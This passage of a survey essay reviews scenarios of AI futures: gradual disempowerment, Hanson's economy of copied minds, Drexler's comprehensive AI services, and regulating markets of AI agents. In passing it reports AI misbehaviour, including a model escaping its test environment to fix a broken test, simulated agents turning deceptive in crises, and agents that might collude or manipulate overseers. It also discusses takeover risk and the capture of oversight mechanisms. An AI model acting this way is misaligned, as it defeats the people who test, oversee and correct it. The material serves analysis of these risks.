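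In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit doubted that the people nominally in charge of institutions control them even now. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or who spends it. Kulveit thinks government AI would similarly have to serve either the institution or its leader. If it were faithful to the American state as a whole, human officials would end up rubber-stamping its decisions, but if it were faithful to the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship.

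A commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way with such examples in mind. If humans lost power to AI in the same way, those in charge would notice and fight back, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

Two of the paper's authors also questioned whether leaders would follow good advice, since political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, and those who refused would find it harder to keep up. Even if all leaders wanted to stop, they might disagree about how to divide the benefits.

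Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 frontier developers in several rival blocs, so that hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree. One country's AI couldn't confirm that another country's AI would keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code, which the other country wouldn't allow. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, and developers might stop offering anything else. Davidson found this version coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. The number of developers matters more here than in the original argument, because each additional one makes agreement harder.

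As with Christiano and Critch, the dispute is partly about what alignment means. Kulveit's claim applies to AI that does what its developer wants and copes tolerably well when those wishes conflict. He agrees that the danger would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

### Gradual damage that ends in a collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any crisis, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related path that ends in one. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

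Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems alone would have destroyed civilization.

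The damage in this scenario comes from many AI systems and spreads through particular sectors, whereas a superintelligence could affect everything at once. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends centralized international control for the decisive risk from superintelligence, much like the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share warning signs, as financial regulators do.

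She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as evidence. The pandemic did show how quickly a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it, and accumulative risk requires a permanent collapse.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster with as little opposition as both accounts describe. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on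 strike and demanded protection from AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government can control how companies use AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. This change could come long before the technology does. Such expectations are already reaching a wide public. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment to readers as possibly the hardest AI doom scenario to stop.

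Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose model allows for temporary recoveries. His historical examples also come from societies that needed human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to change. But he is probably right that many people will feel threatened while their work still matters, and they could use the influence it gives them to win lasting protections. Differences between countries help less, because a country that slows down still has to compete with the others. Jedlička doesn't predict that resistance would succeed, and he notes that the existing order may come out stronger if a government suppresses an uprising.

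### What would make the loss permanent

The weakest part of the argument is the step from losing influence to losing it forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats these as separate conditions, so people must lose both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence on AI is not enough, just as a city can depend on its power company without being ruled by it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why regaining influence would be difficult, but they do not show when it would become impossible.

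Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to fill in this step. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention push governments towards visible crises, which use up the money and experts that long-term planning needs. Once a government's capacity for long-term planning falls below some threshold, the government can no longer rebuild it, because doing so would compete for resources with crisis response and with AI systems that already do the work. Those systems meanwhile keep applying the values that people gave them decades earlier.

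In Sahoo's simulation, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, they still pass it, but after 25 to 35 years. The point of no return is built into the model, so the simulation can't show that real governments have one.

### Remedies

Davidson would leave much of this work for later because the process is gradual, so people could study it as it happens and use powerful AI to respond. Kulveit and colleagues want research now on how much influence people are losing, how to protect it, and how very large groups of people and AI systems behave. They also suggest human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenues. Sahoo would add constitutionally protected budgets for preventing disasters and require people to deliberate on the most important decisions, even if this is slower.

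Taxing AI can replace lost wages, but it also makes the state more dependent on AI profits, which is how the problem began in the schooling example. *Position* proposes passing a token tax before governments lose their reason to help citizens. Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People's incomes would then not depend on a new political decision every year.

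Drago and Laine want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe leads people to call for centralized control. They also want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and eventually AI aligned to each individual user. Finally, they want to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. By their own argument, competition is part of the difficulty, because a country that keeps people in charge of its economy or army puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Many remedies would therefore probably require an international agreement.

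## Economies of copied minds

Since the 1990s, Robin Hanson has defended a version of Tom Davidson's hope that people could live on what they own once nobody needs their work. Hanson considers a world in which software copies of human minds do almost all the work. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) set out the basic economics, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded this into a detailed forecast of a crowded, highly competitive society.

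An emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and combine the models into a copy of the whole brain. If the scan and the models were good enough, the em would behave as the original person would. The engineers wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works.

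Hanson assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that people can make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an em. He also assumes that ems arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he guessed from talking to veteran AI researchers that machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has advanced far faster than that, so his second assumption looks weaker now. His scenario is now more useful as a model of labour that can be copied than as a forecast about brain scans.

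### Why pay falls to the cost of a copy

Hanson's original example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even start with a loan for its hardware and repay it from its wages. She can keep making copies as long as the pay stays above the minimum she would accept. A few lawyers like her are enough to push the wage for contract law down to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of the same woman.

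In the io9 interview, Hanson gives a rule for where the wage settles:

wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + competition premium

The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware for one em costs $2,000 a year, training a lawyer costs $1 million, and each copy works for a year. With 10 copies, each has to earn $100,000 to cover the training. With 10,000 copies, each has to earn only $100. If the premium is $150, the wage with 10,000 copies is $2,250 a year. If hardware prices halve, the wage falls to $1,250. A human lawyer who needs $20,000 a year to live can't compete at either wage.

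*The Age of Em* predicts that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. The typical em would be as capable as the best humans but earn close to subsistence pay.

The predicted fall in wages depends on having many sellers. If one company owned every copy of the only good em lawyer, it could charge nearly as much as a human lawyer does and keep the difference between that fee and the cost of running the copy. Hanson expects some families of copies to try something similar by agreeing on how many copies to make. Laws could also hold wages up, but a place with a high minimum wage would lose business to places without one, and employers would be tempted to run hidden copies. The prediction therefore applies to a multipolar world. A single world power could prevent the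 fall in wages or take all the profit for itself.

### How fast such an economy could grow

Today a company that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of skilled people to operate them, so each new machine adds less than the last. That limit disappears if factories can produce workers as fast as equipment. Hanson's best-known estimate is that the economy would then double every month. At that rate, output would grow almost 17 million-fold in two years (24 doublings).

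Hanson's main evidence is historical. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he writes that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. Hanson concludes that another such jump would bring doubling times of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. A month is within that range, but if output doubled every three months, it would grow only 256-fold in two years. Two jumps are also not much to extrapolate from.

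A more cautious estimate comes from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a formal model that covers any machine able to replace human workers. It gives the steady growth rate of output as

growth = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) ÷ (1 − *β* − *γ*)

Here *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* is the growth of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With *a* at 1%, *h* at 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years (*p* of about 34.7%), output grows by 4.3% a year, much as it does now.

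When machines can do human work, labour's weight of 0.25 moves from *α* (human labour) to *γ* (computers). The slow growth of the human population no longer affects economic growth, and the rapid fall in computer prices affects it far more. The growth rate becomes (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23, or about 45% a year. Output then doubles every 18 months and grows about 2.5-fold in two years. If people still insist on human service for some things, so that *α* stays at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

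Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, calls monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. He argues in his Econlib review that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate, and in a later Econlib post he says that the economy will never double in a year. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He says that obstacles may have delayed those jumps but people eventually overcame them, and that the first city or nation to do so with ems might quickly dominate the world.

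Caplan's "never" seems too strong, since even the cautious model comes close to annual doubling under fairly ordinary assumptions. But he is right that there is little evidence for a doubling time of one month specifically. The fall in wages doesn't depend on that figure.

### Wealth with nobody to enjoy it

Hanson expects competition to select for ems who work hard and value life even when it is hard or short. An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per working hour as a copy that works eight hours and then ends. Most ems would therefore be short-lived copies. Hanson doesn't think these lives have to be miserable, because ems need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and beautiful virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a mind. He thinks an em might regard a copy's end as a part of its life that it won't remember.

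Nick Bostrom (2004) sees a much worse possibility in the same process. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagines uploaded minds that begin to outsource their mental skills. They pay for time on an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally an executive module that makes their personal decisions. More efficient minds gradually displace those that insist on thinking for themselves. The result could be a very rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but love, jokes, games and friendship disappear because constant drudgery is more productive.

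Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen. He argues that tastes for play and art were useful to our ancestors, but that nobody has good grounds for confidence that they will stay useful. Slow human reproduction has helped keep average incomes well above subsistence, and minds that can copy themselves in days would remove that protection. Perhaps play and art would survive as ways of showing off ability, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts it, because minds that copy themselves don't need to court anyone, and an auditor could certify their abilities more efficiently. A reader in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion asked why, in that case, men don't already woo women with an accountant's certificate. The objection is a good one, though present-day competition may be too weak to force the change.

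Hanson and Bostrom differ largely because Hanson assumes that nobody can rearrange the parts of an em's mind. The outsourcing Bostrom describes begins when people can separate and recombine those parts. Hanson agrees that the em era would end around then and says little about what would follow. The two accounts could therefore describe successive stages of the same future.

Bostrom returned to these worries in the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks it is unclear whether ems would be happy. Selection would favour those who like work, and happiness might make them work harder. But in the long run, artificial minds may lack valuable experiences if such experiences don't help them earn wages. Hanson compares people who recoil from this prospect to parents tempted to disown their children, and advises them to look closely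 at how their descendants would live before deciding.

Bostrom thinks society could protect minds that enjoy life by subsidizing them and taxing outsourcing. But a country that did this alone would lose ground to countries that didn't. He concludes that only a singleton could control the process. He sees the competition itself as the danger, even if every competitor is peaceful and law-abiding.

### Would ems be slaves?

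Caplan thinks Hanson's ems are too human, and argues in another Econlib post that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Owners could choose docile, hard-working people to copy. They could then threaten a few dozen copies to find out how well they can perform, and punish any other copy that does worse. Caplan also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he thinks the outcome would be great, with humans rich and safe and no victims. Bostrom's unconscious economy, by contrast, is a catastrophe because no people remain to benefit from it.

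Hanson replies that slavery has been the exception in history, and that it offers little profit when free workers earn barely more than their upkeep. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and ems would mostly do skilled work. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed. Hanson adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to expect good treatment, unless someone killed them against their will.

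The commenter Peter McCluskey raised a practical problem with Caplan's picture. Hanson expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so an owner who checked on such workers once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time. McCluskey expected a company under that much human control to be too static to compete with one whose em managers had more freedom.

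### Living on capital

Even if ems are free and content, human survival depends on property. Hanson says that most people would need assets such as shares, land or patents, and that those without them might have to rely on charity. But humans start out owning everything, and if they keep even a small part of a huge economy, they could live comfortably. Caplan, taking this at face value, thinks it odd to call such people marginalized, since they would be shareholders and the ems would work for them.

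Hanson compares humans to retirees to explain why ems would keep paying them. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because some retirees are their friends and relatives. Ems would use the same systems as humans and expect to retire too. Hanson also argues that war is more likely between groups that live apart; short people, for example, live among tall people and don't conspire to murder them. He therefore advises against segregating ems, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

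Caplan objects that ems live through millennia in one human year, so a 0.5% chance per em generation that they seize human property becomes, by his estimate, about 40% per human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25-year generations, there would be 40, and the risk would be about 18%. This is still alarming, although the 0.5% is only an illustration. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and only for the year or two he expects the em era to last.

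People could also lose their position without any theft. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares future humans to Europe's landed aristocracy. Aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players. New fortunes came from factories and railways, often started with small loans, and landowners couldn't tell which ventures would succeed or how much rent they could charge each one. Investors today also can't buy a share of every start-up, and they have limited control over the managers of the companies they own. Millidge expects AI founders and managers to have even larger advantages over human investors.

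Millidge argues that human owners would need to capture all new wealth to keep their position, because even a 1% leak to AI systems compounds. But the effect on people's wealth depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the human share of the economy shrinks by 1% each time the economy doubles. After 24 doublings, people still own 79% of it and are about 13 million times richer. If their share instead halves with each doubling, it becomes negligible, but they stay exactly as rich as they were at the start. They become poorer only if their share shrinks faster than that. Millidge thinks people might live in great abundance while losing control of the future. They could still lack particular things, since Hanson expects rents to keep most humans out of em cities.

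Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument for the opposite result. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, then everyone earns the same return and each person's share of wealth stays what it is today. The two predictions differ mainly in whether they assume AI systems can own things. The aristocrats lost their position to other people, but humanity as a whole can lose wealth to AI systems only if those systems can keep what they earn. Millidge proposes preventing independent AI populations that can copy and support themselves.

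Guive Assadi proposes property rights for AI systems. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AI systems that owned property would want property to be secure, and wouldn't expropriate humans because doing so might disrupt capital markets. His argument doesn't depend on people doing any useful work. But Bostrom points out that robbery can be subtle, for example when a powerful group gets governments to pass laws in its favour. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also warns that society in general would have less incentive to care about people, and that would include the state, which property rights depend on.

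### Ems and other labour that can be copied

The wage rule applies to any worker that someone can train once and copy cheaply, including an AI model, whether or not it comes from a brain scan. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly concludes that if AI can do all human work, wages can't rise above the value of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

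Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI. In his model, computing power stays valuable however much of it there is, and replacing a person always takes a certain amount of it. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper, which lowers wages. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would greatly speed up growth and reduce labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Faster growth and a shrinking labour share therefore look like fairly general results, while starvation wages depend on a model's assumptions.

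Hanson's reassurance depends much more on the workers being ems, who would remember being human, have human friends and expect to retire. AI systems built from scratch might have none of these reasons to respect human property, leaving mainly the shared interest in stable markets that Assadi relies on. Bostrom's worry may also apply sooner to such systems, because they might never have had an inner life, whereas ems would begin with whatever inner life a copied brain has and might lose it through competition.

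## Superintelligence as a market of services

Hanson's ems are whole minds, but Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI has to consist of minds. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford, describes a world in which people get superhuman help from a large stock of AI services. A service is a task done for a client, such as translating a book or steering a car, usually with limited time and resources. Once the stock covers nearly every task people might want done, including developing new services, Drexler calls it "comprehensive AI services".

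He was arguing against a common picture of superintelligence, in which one AI agent (a system that plans and acts to achieve goals) keeps improving itself until it far surpasses everyone else. Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which designs its own successor, is fairly close to that picture.

### Faster research without a self-improving agent

Like many of his opponents, Drexler assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any task people do. AI research consists of such tasks, so AI can take it over one task at a time, and each task it takes over speeds up the rest. When Drexler wrote, programs were already finding better designs for neural networks and better settings for training them, though people still had to choose which designs the programs would search.

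These tasks are only loosely connected. One group can design chips while another looks for better training methods, and neither has to be good at everything. Their work improves the technology they share. Drexler thinks it would be harder to build one self-modifying agent to do all this work, because the agent would still have to do every task and nobody could test the parts separately.

Drexler explains general ability in a similar way, by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems. An expert who could no longer form new memories could still solve those problems. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer learns. On Drexler's account, no single system has to be able to do everything. If no existing service can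 do a job, the development services build one that can, so the general ability lies in the full set of services.

A service can also have extensive knowledge without having broad goals. A superhuman translator would need knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but its only task would be to turn one text into another.

A developer can also pool data from many copies of a service. If 10,000 self-driving cars send their data to one developer, it gains 10,000 hours of experience for every hour they drive, and the training cost per car is one ten-thousandth of the total. This favours large developers. Drexler accepts that fast progress with private tools could leave one group far ahead, and says his model fits either a concentrated or a dispersed industry. One company or state might therefore supply all the services, so a world with many services is not necessarily multipolar.

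### A worked case: engineering design

Drexler's most detailed example is a set of systems for engineering design. Suppose a city uses them to plan a footbridge. Officials describe what they want to a conversational system in ordinary language and sketches. A second system turns the description into a formal specification, with loads, costs and safety limits, and asks about anything unclear. A third repeatedly proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, saving useful results in a shared library. Other systems compare the best designs with competing ones and look for ways they might fail. People then decide what to build, and reports on how the bridge performs help developers improve the next version of the systems.

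Human review doesn't slow this process much, because finding out what the city wants is part of designing a good bridge. AI can also make the review easier by predicting what people would object to and pointing officials to the few choices that most need their attention.

Biomedical research is a harder case. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent agent to cure cancer, and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler answers that cancer research is many jobs, and that funders, regulators, doctors and patients already control different parts of it. AI could do the technical and managerial work without any one system having "cure cancer" as its goal, so nobody would have to define human welfare for a machine before the research could begin.

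Drexler also expects pressure for efficiency to keep systems on task. Developers favour components that waste no computation, which he says would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This pressure removes wasteful systems, but the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story do their jobs well, so developers who test for performance would keep them. Drexler's better safeguard is to have independently built systems criticize one another's proposals, and he argues that developers could readily prevent them from colluding.

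### What Drexler predicts and what he recommends

Drexler predicts that developers will continue to automate research piece by piece, and that superhuman services will exist, or readily could, before superhuman general agents do. He recommends that developers follow this path deliberately by building systems for particular tasks, keeping the systems that develop AI separate from the ones people use, and testing the parts before combining them. He considers it fortunate that his recommendation matches his prediction, because developers will adopt safety measures more readily if these fit what they already do.

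Drexler's best-known claim is that general, self-modifying agents "offer no compelling value". If services can do everything such an agent could do, companies and armies have little practical reason to accept the extra risk. He still thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of doing so.

### The dangers of services

Drexler says that his model "brings ample risks". Criminals and aggressive governments could use the same services as everyone else. Even without malice, a service that helps one person may threaten another's job, privacy or safety, and governments would have to choose between legitimate interests. Other services would please the people they harm, as addictive games and misleading news already do. Competition makes this worse, because a developer whose AI gives appealing advice may win customers from one whose AI gives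 good advice.

The development services are also a danger because they could build the agents that Drexler hopes people will avoid. Someone might release a system with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. A group of services could also begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler calls for more research on when that would happen.

Most of these dangers come from many people using AI for conflicting purposes. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he worried less about whether organizations could align their AI than about whether those organizations had good aims. He thought the greatest AI threat over the next 10 to 20 years was instability, for example from propaganda that swings elections, an arms race that ends in war, or a hacking system let loose on the computers society depends on.

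### Defences built before the agents arrive

Drexler is more hopeful about rogue agents, because he expects the rest of the world to have powerful AI first. By Bostrom's definition, an AI agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategy only if it substantially exceeds everyone else's combined ability in that area. An agent that could break into any computer from 2019 would have no such advantage over defenders with equally good AI and far more computing power.

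Drexler suggests that defenders use this head start. AI systems would compete to design attacks and defences in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. People would deploy the winning defences with ample resources, then watch for and stop physical preparations that could become dangerous. Superhuman advice could also help people build agents more safely.

All this depends on the defences coming first. If someone thought that an agent could seize control before the defences were ready, the agent would have the compelling value that Drexler denies. Whoever ran the defences would also have enormous power, because they could watch and restrain every dangerous actor, and rival states might not trust one another with it. If those states put a single body in charge, the result would come close to Bostrom's singleton. Drexler wants the defences to be impartial and purely defensive, but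 he sets aside the question of how competing powers would establish them.

### Do buyers want agents?

The main objection to Drexler is that people don't want advice or components. They want an AI that gets the whole job done. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay about the simpler proposal that AI should only provide information while people approve and carry out every action. As the AI gets faster, the human becomes the bottleneck. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, then

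overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

If the AI and its reviewer each need ten minutes for a decision, making the AI ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster. Even an instant AI would only double the speed, while a competitor without a reviewer has no such limit.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves but later mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Branwen adds that agents should become more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a system that can't act.

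The argument about delay is stronger against advice-only AI than against Drexler's proposal, because many of his services are agents, including self-driving cars. "Agents are great," he said in the talk. "The question is what kind and for what scope." A self-driving car plans and acts, but its task ends when the passenger arrives. Drexler also argues that people could set goals for automated research and watch for trouble without approving each step.

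Buyers might not keep the scope of each service narrow. A company with an AI that pays invoices may next want one that manages its whole budget, and then one that decides how to grow the company, since each step saves the trouble of passing work between systems. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo broadly agrees that services will surpass people in many areas before any single system does so in general. But he thinks that Drexler underestimates how far the services may converge into something like one goal-directed agent, and that Drexler's model may describe the early stage of AI development better than the dangerous stage.

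### What developers have built since

Since 2019, events have fit Drexler's account of how people use AI better than his account of how developers make it. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler still thought that the world looked much like his model. But he accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely even though services had made them less valuable. He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of combining many abilities in one system, though he didn't think they refuted it.

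Developers have since worked hard on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intend. As an early sign, it cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

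By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a survey in which 35% of businesses had adopted AI agents within two years and another 44% planned to. Ruan also reports that more than 770,000 agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though only about 90,000 were active during a three-week study. These figures are second-hand, and Ruan's organization promotes a blockchain for governing agents, so they are better evidence that demand is growing than of how large it is.

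The objection therefore looks right about what buyers want. Drexler still has a point about scope, because most agents work on assigned tasks, and each new model comes from a developer's training process rather than from an agent rewriting itself. But this is only current practice, and buyers may not keep tasks limited as agents become more reliable.

A few general models now supply many services, which is a less obvious problem for Drexler's proposal. His safeguards need independent critics, but a proposer and its critic may now be copies of the same model with different instructions, and so share its flaws.

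### General ability from many lesser agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, develops Drexler's idea but assumes that AI systems will be agents. It argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with different skills and tools that has general ability even though no single agent does.

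In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could produce alone.

Cost is one reason to expect such networks. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough, and specialist agents can charge even less. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. The network stays sparse and general ability arrives later if connecting agents remains expensive, but the network could grow faster than its safeguards if connecting them becomes almost free.

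Testing each model separately could miss general ability that emerges from a network of agents. Suppose, to simplify, that general ability requires ten skills and each of three agents has four of them. Each agent scores only 40%, but together they might cover all ten. General ability could emerge suddenly when someone introduces a better way to divide up tasks, even though no agent has changed. It could also emerge so gradually that there is no clear moment to notice. The network might hire people for narrow or physical jobs while setting the goals itself.

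Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to test groups of agents as well as individual ones. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups can solve and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information, because these might be turning into the core of a more general system.

The case that a patchwork will come first was stronger when single agents were weaker. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours, but the leading models have since gone well beyond that. A single model may therefore become general before any network of weaker ones does. Their concern about groups would still apply, because several general agents could also do things together that no test of one agent would reveal. Tomašev and colleagues intend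 their proposals for that case too.

### Rules for a market of agents

Training one model cannot align a whole network of agents, so Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the market in which agents deal with one another. Agents would work in a controlled environment, with monitored connections to the internet, banks and other real systems. Each would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and tamper-proof records would let investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents. Before a high-stakes job, an agent would have to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it acted maliciously or negligently. Sudden surges of activity would trigger automatic slowdowns or a halt, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

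Other rules would make agents pay for the harm they do to the rest of the market. An agent adding material to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of it were redundant, because redundant material makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. It would pay little if the information were new and verifiable. Small taxes on each interaction could discourage agents from flooding others with requests.

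These market rules are the first of four layers. The second sets minimum safety standards for each agent, the third is monitoring and human oversight, and the fourth is the law, including liability, insurance and limits on how much power any group of agents can accumulate. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed one failure in ten, one in 10,000 would get past all four, compared with one in ten if a shared weakness made every layer miss the same failures.

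The paper identifies several problems with its own plan. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. The paper suggests safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but acknowledges that the risks of complex tasks are hard to price in advance. Ruan describes a simulated economy, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than honest agents, although nobody had rewarded them for deception. One simulation proves little about real markets, but it illustrates the incentive that the rules would have to overcome.

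Isolating a market of agents also makes it less useful. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, and every connection that allows this could also let harm out. People could check important actions, but agents might overwhelm them with requests or manipulate them. Competitors would also need to join the market, since businesses could otherwise move their agents to countries with looser rules, as in Critch's Production Web. Tomašev and colleagues call for international standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven.

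Finally, someone has to run the identity register, the records and the emergency stop. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. They want several independent overseers with the authority to intervene. That would make capture harder, but the overseers might have to agree on an emergency stop while the agents act much faster than the overseers can.

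## AI as a normal technology

Drexler asks developers to limit AI systems to bounded tasks so that people stay in charge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in charge without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws, partly because society adopts powerful technologies slowly. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027* and often read as the main alternative to it.

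Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. They describe the future they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and recommend that people treat AI like other powerful technologies.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides progress into four stages and illustrates them with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, organizations and habits adapt; his example is extreme personalization. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this picture with *AI 2027*, where superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory.

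In a hypothetical example, a new kind of medical AI takes one year to invent, two to turn into products, five to reach most hospitals and twelve to change how hospitals work, for a total of 20 years. If AI made the invention stage ten times faster, the whole process would still take 19.1 years. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say little about self-improving AI.

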